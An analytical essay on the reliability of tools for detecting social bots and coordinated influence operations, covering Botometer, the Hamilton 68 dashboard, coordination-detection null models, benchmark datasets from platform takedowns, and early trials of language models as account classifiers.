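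Gallwitz and Kreil's other sample came from a study of vaccine-critical posts in the United States that had labeled 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts as bots. They selected 132 of these, 11 of which no longer existed, and judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be people or organizations with no sign of automation. These included pediatricians, a trauma surgeon, a former director at the World Health Organization and several people who had shared an appeal for a sick dog that mentioned vaccinations. The other five used some automation, for example to post job openings, but none of them was spreading vaccine-critical material.

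### The developers' reply and the end of live scores

Cresci and colleagues (2023), including two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, answer the criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They define a bot as any account that is wholly or partly automated. By that definition, Gallwitz and Kreil were wrong to label accounts human when apps cross-posted their tweets or software posted their headlines. They also note that staff usually run politicians' accounts through dedicated software, and that the German replication used a different model from the original study. Much of the fivefold jump in "bots" that Gallwitz and Kreil attributed to the tool's unreliability could have come from the change of model.

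These are fair points, but they don't justify the flagged lists. A woman who has tweeted once is not partly automated. Staff and software don't explain the Congress result either, since politicians presumably didn't stop using them between 2018 and 2019. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had flagged at the strict cutoff. Only one showed anything like automation (her account copied her Facebook posts to Twitter), and most of the others had been inactive.

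Cresci and colleagues also complain that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected just 0.04 percent of the flagged German accounts. That percentage matters very little, because a sample's reliability depends on its size, not on the share of the population it covers. Since none of the 109 accounts inspected were bots, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the flagged accounts were social bots. That could still be about 7,000 accounts, so Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they call zero the best guess for German party followers. The complaint about suspended accounts is more serious, because the platform may have removed the bots. Yet even if all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample were bots, 88 percent of the sample would still be human.

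Gallwitz and Kreil tested one tool, which is too little to support their verdict that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed." Their 2022 claim that they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot is also hard to maintain given the automated comment clusters in Meta's recent takedowns. The two sides are closer on practice than their tone suggests, since Cresci and colleagues accept that supervised classifiers like Botometer transfer poorly to new kinds of account and advise researchers always to check some of the results by hand.

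Their dispute over the definition of a bot matters less to a moderator than to a researcher counting bots, because automation is not the same as deception. A news agency's automatic feed deceives nobody, but a contractor's staff who type every comment by hand under invented names do deceive people, and their accounts might get low bot scores. Yang and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2019 that classifiers like theirs do poorly on coordinated bots that post human-written material.

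In September 2020 the team released a fourth version, which Indiana University's *Botometer V4* (2020) presents as more accurate and transparent. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that it performed better overall, but thought that their concerns about other languages and changing scores still applied. The live service ended because the team lost access to data. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform withdrew free access to its programming interface after Elon Musk acquired it, which halted many research projects. According to the notes to OSoMe's *botometer* software package, the current version, Botometer X, works in "archival mode" and returns scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, so those scores don't reflect what accounts have done since. The team released a new programming interface for it in June 2024. Users who have their own data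 can still request new scores, according to Indiana University's catalog entry, *Botometer Pro Api*.

### A few fakes among a million people

Botometer's developers assumed that 15 percent of accounts were bots. Accounts that belong to influence operations are much rarer, which lowers a detector's precision. Suppose that 1,000,000 accounts take part in a debate about sanctions and that 200 of them belong to an operation. A detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag 190 of those 200 accounts, along with 9,998 of the 999,800 genuine ones. Only 190 of the 10,188 flagged accounts would be fake, a precision of about 1.9 percent.

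To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, the detector could make only about 21 false positives for its 190 correct detections. That is a false-positive rate of roughly 0.002 percent, almost five hundred times lower. Such a rate is difficult to demonstrate, because a test on 10,000 genuine accounts would probably produce no errors even if the true rate were several times higher.

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of evidence without reference to the base rate. It measures how many times more often a sign appears among an operation's accounts than among genuine ones. For this detector, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95 percent divided by 1 percent, or 95. Bayes' theorem takes a simple form when probabilities are written as odds:

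odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before the flag, the odds that an account is fake are 200 to 999,800, or 1 to 4,999. Multiplying by the flag's likelihood ratio of 95 gives odds of about 1 to 53, the same 1.9 percent probability as before. A 90 percent probability, or odds of 9 to 1, would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 × 4,999, or about 45,000. Botometer's strict cutoff had a likelihood ratio of about 8 in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's full set and less than 2 with the German politicians.

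The same detector is much more useful on a population where fakes are common.

| Share of examined accounts that are fake | Precision of the detector (95% recall, 1% false-positive rate) | Likelihood ratio needed for 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.9% | about 45,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 891 |
| 15 in 100 | 94% | 51 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 9 |

If the moderator runs the detector on everybody who posted about sanctions, the result is a list of mostly real sanctions critics with a few fakes. A language model or a hurried employee who receives only that list can't tell it from a list of accounts already tied to a contractor, because the accounts on both are labeled "flagged."

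Gallwitz and Kreil explain that estimating how common bots are by counting flagged accounts is circular, because the right cutoff score depends on how common bots are. In their German sample, lowering the cutoff from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the apparent share of bots from 51.8 to 67 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of accounts by hand, including some that the tool did not flag.

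### Signs that share a cause

No single public trace has a likelihood ratio of 45,000, so a moderator might combine several weaker signs. Suppose the moderator looks for accounts that posted during the same hour, used the same slogan and linked to the same petition. Each sign appears in 72 percent of the operation's accounts and 2 percent of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 36. If the signs were independent within each group, multiplying the three ratios would give a combined ratio of 46,656, which is above 45,000.

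Multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, so that having one sign does not make another more likely, either among the operation's accounts or among genuine people. If the signs were independent, about 8 of the 999,800 genuine people would show all three, along with about 75 of the operation's accounts, and a moderator who removed them all would be right 90 percent of the time.

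But the signs have a common cause. A campaign organizer sends one message telling supporters when to post, what to write and which petition to link to, so the 2 percent who post in that hour are largely the same 2 percent who use the slogan and the link. In the extreme case where the signs always occur together, about 20,000 genuine people would show all three, alongside 144 of the operation's accounts. The chance that any one of these accounts was fake would be 0.7 percent. The second and third signs would add no evidence, because they could be predicted from the first.

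The correct calculation takes each new sign among the accounts that already show the earlier ones:

combined ratio = [P(A | fake) / P(A | genuine)] × [P(B | A, fake) / P(B | A, genuine)] × …

Among accounts that posted in that hour, the petition link is further evidence that an account is fake only to the extent that fake accounts share it more often than genuine ones. Campaigns like the peace group make the two rates nearly equal, so the link adds little. A stolen profile picture would be much stronger evidence, because an organizer's message gives real members no reason to steal one.

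Repression can also be a shared cause of several warning signs. A dissident who fears arrest may open a new account, use no photograph, connect through a VPN and delete old posts. A system that treats these as four separate warnings will be most confident in flagging the people with the most to fear. A classifier with a thousand features can have the same problem. An account that has tweeted once has almost no posting rhythm, vocabulary or retweet network, which may partly explain why Botometer scored such accounts close to the maximum.

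### How sure a moderator has to be

The probability that an account is fake doesn't settle what to do about it. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against a genuine person and C_FN the cost of leaving a fake account alone, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of fakery is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

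p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50 percent, which Gallwitz and Kreil describe as optimal for a classifier because it minimizes the number of errors. If wrongly removing a person is nine times as bad as missing a fake, the bar is 90 percent. The bar applies to each account, whereas precision is an average over all the flagged accounts. A list with 90 percent precision may contain some accounts that are almost certainly fake and others that are only about 50 percent likely to be, and a 90 percent bar would prevent the removal of the uncertain ones.

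The bar is lower for milder measures. Suppose that a puzzle would stop a fake account, and that making a genuine person solve it does a tenth of the harm of missing a fake. The bar is then 1/11, or about 9 percent. That is still well above the 1.9 percent from the example, so a moderator could not justify giving the puzzle to everyone the detector flagged unless the harm to a genuine person were less than about a fifty-third of the harm from a missed fake.

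People will disagree about whether false positives or missed bots are worse. When Yang and colleagues surveyed 731 visitors to Botometer's website in 2018, respondents as a whole worried equally about both errors. Occasional users worried more about false positives, and frequent users worried more about missed bots. Yang and colleagues suggest that an occasional user may be checking their own account, while an advertiser may be checking a celebrity's followers. Platforms are biased toward avoiding missed operations, because those can bring bad headlines and hearings, while a wrongful removal mostly hurts the user.

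The formula also treats each mistake separately, which suits spam better than politics. If a detector removes all two hundred members of the peace campaign because they share a pattern, the debate loses an organized viewpoint. That is surely worse than two hundred unrelated errors spread across topics, so C_FP should rise when a detector's mistakes are likely to fall on one side. C_FN is often small because most known operations reach few people, but it can be large for those that reach many.

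### Six hundred accounts on a secret list

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a program of the German Marshall Fund, launched Hamilton 68 in August 2017 as an early-warning system for Russian information operations. The public could see which hashtags, topics and websites the tracked accounts were promoting, but not the names of the accounts. The Alliance said it kept the list secret to protect the people on it from harassment, but this also meant that outsiders couldn't check whether they belonged there.

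J.M. Berger devised the selection technique. *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* (Berger, 2017) describes a mixed population that included "patriotic" pro-Russian users with loose or no connections to the Russian government, and very active users who amplified Russian media themes and might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. The Alliance later explained that it chose networks that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations, then used an algorithm to pick the most influential accounts. Its staff did not review every account individually. Choosing by influence probably favored genuine people, since fake accounts tend to have trouble attracting an audience.

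Berger's paper states these limits openly. The Alliance's summaries were less careful, and its first-year report called the list "roughly 600 Twitter accounts connected to Kremlin influence operations". Much of the press left out the qualifications the Alliance did give. In January 2018 the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo spread in support of publishing a Republican memo that criticized the FBI, and major news outlets widely cited the dashboard. An Alliance spokesman told the Associated Press that the campaign was "the most coordinated such effort" since the launch, according to Wikipedia's article *Alliance for Securing Democracy*. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff then wrote to Twitter and Facebook, citing the Alliance. Around the same time the Alliance publicly clarified what its data did and did not represent.

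In late 2017, Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the list from the dashboard's requests to Twitter's API. The journalist Matt Taibbi published their findings in January 2023, using internal documents that the company had let him see. According to his article for Racket News, 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia. The Twitter Files quote the staff's conclusion that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Taibbi's thread *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR* (2023) quotes an executive who wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots". Taibbi also contacted people on the list, including the conservative commentator Dennis Michael Lynch; Joe Lauria, the editor of Consortium News, who said that such projects exist to enforce an official narrative; and Rod Bishop, a British man who said he supported Ukraine.

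Operators can hide their location, so the number of Russian-run accounts could be well above the 36 registered in Russia. But Twitter had the technical records and still did not find the list strongly Russian, while the Alliance had only the accounts' public behavior to go on.

In its 2023 reply, the Alliance for Securing Democracy says it never called the accounts Russian bots and repeatedly told reporters that some were real users and many were outside Russia. It denies targeting conservatives, saying that the accounts' most common topics were nearly always Russia, Ukraine and Syria, and that in posts on Syria and Ukraine they linked most often to the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On #ReleaseTheMemo, it cites data that Twitter released a year later, in which accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign operations mentioned the hashtag more than 5,000 times. It adds that some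 of the people Taibbi named had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state accounts regularly retweeted. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi answers that he asked the Alliance's staff and advisers for an explanation before publishing and got none.

The Alliance is right that reporters misused its data, but its other defenses are weaker. It had selected the accounts because they engaged with Russian material, so finding that they discussed Syria and linked to RT only confirms that the selection worked. The 5,000 mentions do show that foreign operators joined in, but Twitter, not the Alliance, identified those operators. The Alliance itself thought at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably a "very, very small percentage" of the activity around the hashtag. The dashboard could not have separated the operators from American conservatives on the list,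 who had their own reasons to want the memo published. To tell them apart, the Alliance would have needed to compare its accounts with similar Americans who never shared Russian media.

The deeper mistake was to treat agreement with a state's themes as a link to that state. Accounts that a government runs will nearly always repeat its themes, but most accounts that repeat them may have no connection to the government. In the debate with a million accounts, suppose that all 200 of the operation's accounts repeat Moscow's line on sanctions and that 5 percent of genuine users express the same view. That is 49,990 genuine users, so an account repeating the line has a 0.4 percent chance of belonging to the operation. The Alliance's phrase "wittingly or unwittingly linked" covers all 50,190 accounts and makes the problem harder to notice, because nobody can prove that they are not unwittingly linked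 to something.

At the launch, Berger wrote that some people "sincerely hold beliefs that correspond to the views promoted by Russia", that they came to those beliefs in some other way, and that Americans are free to hold them. But the method had no step for distinguishing these people from the others.

The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018, partly because of conversations with Twitter. Its replacement, Hamilton 2.0, followed only official and state-backed accounts that anyone could identify. This was a sound correction because readers could see whose posts they were looking at, but the new dashboard no longer tried to find covert accounts. X cut off its access to Twitter data on July 13, 2023.

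## Coordination detectors tested on 26 known operations

Botometer scored accounts one at a time, so a network of careful personas could pass if each one looked human. A coordination detector instead looks for groups of accounts whose actions match too often, or too closely in time, for them to be independent. Researchers have tested more than twenty of these detectors on the same 26 operations, which Twitter had removed and published. The results are mixed, largely because nobody has settled how much matching to expect from people who are not coordinating.

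### From a shared link to a suspicious group

The researcher first chooses a kind of action, such as reposting the same post, using the same hashtag or sharing the same link. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) calls it a co-action when two accounts do the same thing, and calls the resulting map of accounts a coordination network. Two accounts are linked in the network if they performed a co-action, usually within a set time of each other. Published time limits range from ten seconds to several hours.

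Next, the researcher weights the links. Counting co-actions is the simplest way, but a popular hashtag would then connect thousands of strangers. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, reduce the weight for popular items and for long gaps:

weight of a link = sum over co-actions of e^(−β × gap) / (n − 1)

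The gap is the time between the two accounts' actions, β controls how quickly the evidence fades, and n is the number of accounts that acted on the same item. If only three accounts shared an article, two that shared it at the same moment gain a weight of 1/2. If 1,001 accounts used a hashtag, two simultaneous uses add only 1/1,000. This protects strangers who join a popular conversation, but it does little for the peace campaign, because hardly anyone outside the campaign shares its petition.

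Finally, the researcher drops the weak links and extracts dense groups. *Israel-Hamas War on X* kept only the strongest one in 100,000 of its similarity scores. Many other studies use community detection, software that divides the network into groups whose members have more links to one another than to others. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, point out that this software returns groups for any network, even one with random links. A moderator who runs it on a debate about sanctions will therefore get a list of groups whether or not anybody coordinated.

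The action a detector tracks also matters, because accounts in different operations coordinate different actions. Iannucci and colleagues (2025) compared 20 methods, and the one that counted shared reposts ranked last on average. It failed to detect coordination in the Iranian operations.

### Legislators, fans and campaigners

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) argued that random users alone make too easy a comparison, since real communities also share interests and push messages together. They compared ten operations from Twitter's archive with four sets of genuine accounts: 527 from the US Congress, 568 from the UK Parliament, 818 belonging to academics and security researchers, and 543 chosen more or less at random.

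Six networks represented each community. One linked accounts that reposted each other, and the other five linked accounts that published identical posts, reposted the same post, or used the same hashtag, mention or link within a minute of each other. Seven numbers described each network, such as its number of links and the size of its largest connected group. A random forest, the type of classifier behind Botometer, used these 42 numbers to determine whether a community's activity in a given day or week looked like an operation.

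The classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 on later activity from operations and communities it had already seen. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) On operations and communities that were new to it, F1 fell to 0.71. Recall was still 88 percent, but precision was only 60 percent.

A quarter of the groups in that test were operations. When one in ten were, precision fell to 28 percent, though some of that drop may be due to the training data, which covered two operations instead of five. Operations are far rarer on a real platform, so precision there would be lower still. Each mistake would affect hundreds of people, because the classifier labels a whole community at once.

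Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook genuine activity for an operation. On three of them, a community was reacting to an event. Members of Congress were responding to the State of the Union address on one day and to the president's declaration of a national emergency on another, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday on the third. For the other seven days, they found no obvious cause and relatively little coordination.

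The classifier treated large repost networks as a sign of genuine activity, and large clusters of accounts sharing links within a minute as a sign of an operation. That rule might suit legislators, who often repost their colleagues, but it would penalize a peace campaign whose organizer asks everyone to post a petition at a set time. None of the four comparison communities was a grassroots campaign, so the study did not measure this risk, but the researchers expected political activists to resemble the politicians. They recommended treating coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no classifier would overestimate the number of accounts in operations.

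Fans organize on a much larger scale. Graphika's *(Don't) Blame it on the Bots* (2025) reports that K-pop communities produced over 6 billion tweets in 2019, and 100 million during a single awards show. Fans also mobilized to reverse Twitter's removal of the singer Kim Jong-hyun's account. Graphika, which sells social media analysis, did not run a detector on these fans, so its report doesn't measure how often one would flag them. Still, a tool that looks for many accounts pushing one hashtag at the same time would find many such accounts among them.

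Several of the groups in *Israel-Hamas War on X* closely resemble the peace campaign. Accounts in one group pasted the same sentence about civilians suffering most in war, with a link to a ceasefire petition that the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organization, had openly launched. These accounts had written almost nothing else and reposted heavily, so the researchers suspected that somebody might have used a bot network, but they could not confirm it. Supporters who rarely write their own posts and pasted a ready-made text would look the same. Another group pasted an appeal for Starlink internet access in Gaza, and a third reposted the press office of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community.

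The researchers also simulated removing the 30 accounts that most often reposted the groups' popular posts. This would not have fully suppressed any of the 12 misleading posts they had identified, because the most active accounts mainly promoted advocacy.

### Adding ordinary users to the comparison

Control accounts are ordinary accounts active on the same topics as an operation, used to measure how much matching occurs without an operation. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, collected them for 26 operations that the platform had attributed to 16 state actors. For each day an operation used a hashtag, they found other accounts that used it that day and collected up to 100 posts from each. This produced more than 13 million posts from 303,000 control accounts. The smallest operation, from Russia, had 5 accounts, and the largest,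 from the United Arab Emirates, had 3,658.

Control accounts have overturned one prominent claim. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the claim with the control accounts. At first, its data also seemed to show partnerships, because accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati operations interacted noticeably with Qatar's, and Iran's did with Cuba's.

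They then scored how suspicious each account's interest in another state's network was:

suspiciousness = (share of the account's reposts or replies that went to the other network) × (number of those reposts or replies ÷ number of original posts by the other network)

An account scores high if it reposts little and mostly from a small foreign network, and low if it reposts a lot but only occasionally from a large one. The researchers calculated the same scores for control accounts from the same pair of countries and tested whether the operations' scores tended to be higher. They also compared five kinds of similarity, including shared links, shared hashtags and reposts made within ten seconds.

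None of the 197 tests was significant. For Egypt and the UAE with Qatar, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, which means chance alone would produce differences at least this large almost half the time. People in these countries who discussed the same subjects also interacted with one another. Some of the interaction may have been hostile, since Vargas and colleagues list Qatar among the targets of an Egyptian operation.

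The result does not rule out cooperation between the states. Qatar's operation had only 29 accounts in the data, and a test of whole networks could miss a few accounts that did work together. Pantè and colleagues also had control accounts for only some of the known operations. But the evidence of cooperation that Wang and colleagues reported disappeared when Pantè and colleagues compared it with ordinary behavior.

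### Four definitions of chance

Iannucci and colleagues (2026) centered their method on a null model, a statistical description of how alike accounts would look if nobody were coordinating them. They tested every pair of accounts that had acted on the same item. They studied seven kinds of action: hashtags, links, mentions, replies to the same post, replies to the same account, reposts of the same post, and reposts from the same account.

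Suppose that two accounts share the same article two minutes apart. The method keeps the fact that both shared it but redraws the times at random, 100 times over, following the null model. If 4 of the 100 redraws put the accounts at least as close together as they really were, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.05. The method then combines the p-values for all the items that the two accounts have in common, and converts the result into a score:

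score = −ln(p) − 1

A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2. Independent accounts average zero.

Everything depends on how the model redraws the times. Iannucci and colleagues compared four ways of doing it.

| Null model | Where it places each action | What still looks like coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period ("uniform-modality") | Anywhere between the first and last action of that kind in the data | Almost any closeness in time, including shared waking hours |
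| Account lifetime ("uniform-account") | Anywhere between the account's own first and last action | Shared waking hours and reactions to the same news |
| Daily habits ("account-activity") | On the same date, at an hour when the account usually posts on that weekday | Quick reactions to the same post or article |
| Popularity ("item-virality") | At one of the times when any account acted on the same item | Only closeness beyond the item's general burst of attention |

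Under the whole-period and account-lifetime models, the peace campaign's posts at seven o'clock would look highly coordinated. The daily-habits model allows for members who are usually online in the evening, but not for the organizer's message. Under the popularity model, if almost nobody else shared the petition, the campaign's own burst defines what is normal, so the scores don't show its coordination. The contractor's network could go undetected for the same reason.

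### How strong the signal has to be

Signal strength is the average score of all pairs of accounts in a group, where a pair's score measures how much more closely in time the two accounts act than the null model predicts. It is zero if the members act like independent accounts and rises as their timing becomes harder to explain by chance.

A small coordinated group needs a strong signal to stand out among many accounts, because some unrelated accounts will match by chance. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and a group of 50 accounts for only 1,225 of them. There are also roughly 3 × 10^135 ways to choose 50 accounts from 10,000, and some of those combinations will look coordinated by accident.

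Iannucci and colleagues calculated the signal strengths at which detection becomes possible and then easy. With n accounts in total and k in the coordinated group, the two boundaries for a group of this size are:

detection is impossible below √(2 × ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) = √(2 × ln(200) / 49) ≈ 0.47

detection is easy from √n / (k − 1) = 100 / 49 ≈ 2.04

At a signal of 0.47, the geometric mean p-value for a pair of members is about 0.23, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. At a signal of 2.04, it is about 0.05. A group of 50 therefore only becomes easy to detect around the point where its average pair would narrowly pass the usual test of statistical significance.

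"Impossible" here means that any method's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 34 percent. Between the boundaries, detection is hard. A search through every possible group would succeed at a signal of about 0.66 or higher, but no computer could finish it. The two fast methods in the paper fail below 2.04, though for a group this small, the mathematics doesn't rule out a better one. Between 0.47 and 0.66, nobody has proved whether any method works.

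The same formulas, with an alternative version of the easy boundary for larger groups, show how much the size of the crowd matters.

| Coordinated accounts | All accounts | Impossible below | Easy from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.29 | 5.03 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 20.4 |

Fifty accounts in a debate of a million people would need an average score of 20.4, but Iannucci and colleagues cap individual scores at 20. As with the base rate, a moderator does much better by starting with a smaller set of accounts that already look suspicious on other evidence.

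If a group coordinates equally and independently in all seven kinds of action, combining them lowers the boundaries by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The real operations gained much less because the typical pair shared items in only one or two kinds of action, and different parts of an operation often did different things. Every operation that was easy to detect in the combined data was already easy to detect in a single kind of action.

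These boundaries apply to any group that acts together. Fifty peace campaigners with a signal of 3 would be just as easy to detect as fifty of the contractor's employees, and the score would not help tell the two groups apart.

### Dense groups almost everywhere

Iannucci and colleagues then measured 199 networks from the real operations, most of them covering one operation and one kind of action. They rated 84 percent of the networks easy under the whole-period model and 36 percent under the popularity model. The two models were applied to the same accounts and posts and differed only in how they defined chance.

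The last two columns of the table give the results of a search that removes accounts one by one to find the densest remaining group. The search isn't given the number of accounts in the operation, which a moderator wouldn't know either.

| Null model | Networks rated easy | Average signal of the operations | Networks rated impossible | Of these, networks with a significantly dense group | Of these, networks where the group matched the operation better than chance |
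|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 168 (84%) | 3.43 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Account lifetime | 162 (81%) | 2.57 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Daily habits | 107 (54%) | 0.73 | 51 | 47 | 15 |
| Popularity | 72 (36%) | 0.37 | 14 | 14 | 3 |

With the average signals in the table, 50 coordinated accounts among 10,000 would be easy to detect under the first two models, hard under the daily-habits model and impossible under the popularity model.

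The popularity model's figure is low partly because many links and posts in the sample had only two accounts acting on them. If each account acted once, redrawing the times can never put the two actions further apart than they were, so the p-value is always 1. The model found no signal in half of the networks. The ratings are also approximate, which is why the search sometimes did better than chance in networks rated impossible.

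The search found a significantly dense group in 91 to 96 percent of the 199 networks, depending on the null model. In the networks rated impossible, the median F1 was zero, so the typical group had essentially nothing to do with the operation. Finding a cluster denser than chance would produce, which is the usual check, is therefore almost no evidence that an operation is present.

In the combined data, the densest groups were mostly control accounts. Iannucci and colleagues used a spectral method, which finds the strongest single pattern in the table of pair scores and selects the accounts that contribute most to it. Its median precision was 4 to 22 percent, depending on the null model, and the groups it selected had a coordination signal 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the operations'. Some of those control accounts may be spammers or undiscovered operations, but others are probably genuine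 people who share a cause, a language or a favorite singer.

The same method did well under favorable conditions. For reposts of the same post, under the account-lifetime model, its median F1 was 0.62, while the best of the 20 earlier methods reached 0.39. But Iannucci and colleagues gave the method the number of the operation's accounts in each network. The search without this number had a median F1 of only 0.17 to 0.35, even in the easy networks.

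### Grading detectors on what platforms already catch

The simplest null models recovered the operations best, although they describe ordinary users worst. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that data collection explains this. The datasets contain an operation account's whole history, which can span years, but only scattered days for a control account. The account-lifetime model therefore spreads an operation account's posts over years and a control account's over a much shorter time. Under that model, a two-minute coincidence is much less likely to happen by chance between operation accounts than between control accounts, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in how researchers collected the posts.

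Seckin and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and other problems. Operation accounts that used no hashtags may have no proper counterparts among the controls. Popular hashtags bring very active users and spammers into the control set, and a detector that correctly identifies a spam network there is penalized. The typical control set covered only 31 percent of its operation's hashtags and 44 percent of its active days. If an operation hijacked somebody's account, the real owner's earlier posts are labeled as part of the operation.

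According to the platform's documentation, several of the 26 sets belong together, and merging them would leave 21. About one in twenty accounts in the collection belongs to an operation, a far higher share than in real debates. The operations' posts all date from 2020 or earlier, so the collection contains nothing like the AI-assisted networks in Meta's latest reports.

The field nevertheless depends on these datasets. Pantè and colleagues, both Iannucci papers, and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) use them. New data have been hard to obtain since the platform ended free access to its posts.

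The most serious problem is that the labels come from the platform's own takedowns. An operation that escaped Twitter's investigators is missing from the collection, or its accounts may be among the controls. If Twitter removed a genuine activist by mistake, that person is labeled an operator, and a detector that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. Iannucci and colleagues note that the known operations do not blend into the timing patterns of ordinary users, possibly because Twitter never caught the ones that did. A high score may therefore show only that a detector can find careless operations that a platform would have found anyway.

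Twitter's labels have been wrong at least once. In January 2019, Twitter disclosed 764 accounts in Venezuela that behaved like those of Russia's Internet Research Agency, but said it could not definitively tie them to a foreign government's operation. On February 8 it moved 228 other accounts from its Russian dataset to the Venezuelan network. Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reported that the accounts shared several traits with the Russian ones, including registration through the same obscure phone provider.

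The 228 accounts made Russian activity appear to surge in 2017, and the Senate Intelligence Committee displayed this apparent surge at a hearing in August 2018, before the mistake was corrected. Bloomberg had based an article on the same data, and the correction invalidated central parts of the article. Patrick Warren, an economist at Clemson University who studied the accounts, said that coordination is relatively easy to identify but hard to attribute, even with all of Twitter's private data.

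In June 2019, Twitter published 33 more accounts. It had first connected them to the Russian agency but now believed a commercial company in Venezuela had run them. One of the 26 operations in the benchmark, "Venezuela_2", also has 33 accounts and is probably this group.

The accounts were attributed to the wrong operator but were still part of a manipulation network, so the error would hardly affect a detector's score for separating operations from ordinary users. But it could badly distort a study of cooperation between states, because two halves of one Venezuelan network would have looked like Russia and Venezuela working together.

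In its June statement, Twitter also warned outsiders against searching for accounts that resemble the ones in its archive, because such searches often "wrongly" capture legitimate people who share a political viewpoint. The company had an interest in discouraging outside criticism, but the false alarms that Vargas and colleagues found a year later support the warning. A better test would include campaigns that investigators have confirmed to be genuine, and would count flagging them as an error, but none of the 26 datasets identifies any such campaigns.

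## Language models as judges of accounts

Coordination detectors compare what accounts do and when. A language model can also analyze what they write, and researchers have tried using one to judge directly whether an account is genuine. Software puts the account's posts, sometimes with their times, in a prompt with a definition of an influence operation and an instruction to choose between two labels. The model produces the label that its training makes more likely to follow that text. Researchers can add a few labeled examples to the prompt or fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights by training it on thousands of labeled posts.

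None of this gives the model evidence from outside the posts, but the model may notice contradictions within them, such as a self-described Ohio retiree giving two conflicting accounts of their childhood.

The lack of outside evidence probably explains why the clearest uses of language models in enforcement involve rules about content. In its August 2026 report, Meta describes using them for automated enforcement against a terrorist organization that was trying to re-establish itself. Meta removed about 9,000 of the organization's accounts and other assets. Praise for a banned group breaks the rules no matter who posts it, so reading the post is enough. A post against sanctions breaks no rule, and Meta found the influence operations in the same report through other evidence.

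### Early classifiers and their genuine accounts

Before researchers could ask a language model to judge an account, they trained classifiers on measurable features of posts. Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Content-based features predict social media influence operations*, did this month by month for several campaigns. According to GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows*, the data included 7.2 million posts by 8,000 Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan troll accounts. The features included a post's timing, its word count, whether it linked to a news site and how it related to other messages at the time. The classifiers performed well across countries, platforms and five prediction tasks.

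The genuine accounts were random samples of American users, some from the general population and some from people who posted about politics. Few of them would have argued for the same positions as the operations. Princeton SPIA (2020) reported the researchers' caution that the method needs somebody to have already identified recent campaign activity, and that the distinguishing features change over time and between campaigns. This is what one would expect if the classifiers were partly learning each campaign's current topics.

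In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on influence operations linked to Russia, Ecuador, Venezuela, and jointly to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen post from an operation scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 50 percent. When they simply asked the model whether a tweet belonged to an influence campaign, the AUC was 49 percent.

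Rewording the prompt changed the model's answers a great deal but did not improve them. With a long definition of an influence campaign, the model flagged nearly every tweet, genuine or not. When the researchers replaced the definition with two labeled examples, it flagged almost none. A moderator who tried only one prompt could have badly overestimated or underestimated the number of operatives on the platform.

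Fine-tuning helped, and a model that classified an account's tweets and averaged the results reached an AUC of 76 percent and an F1 of 93 percent. The two figures can't both describe how well it found operators, because finding most of them with few enough false alarms to reach that F1 would put the AUC above 90 percent. The F1 probably includes success at recognizing genuine accounts, which made up between 75 and 98 percent of each test set.

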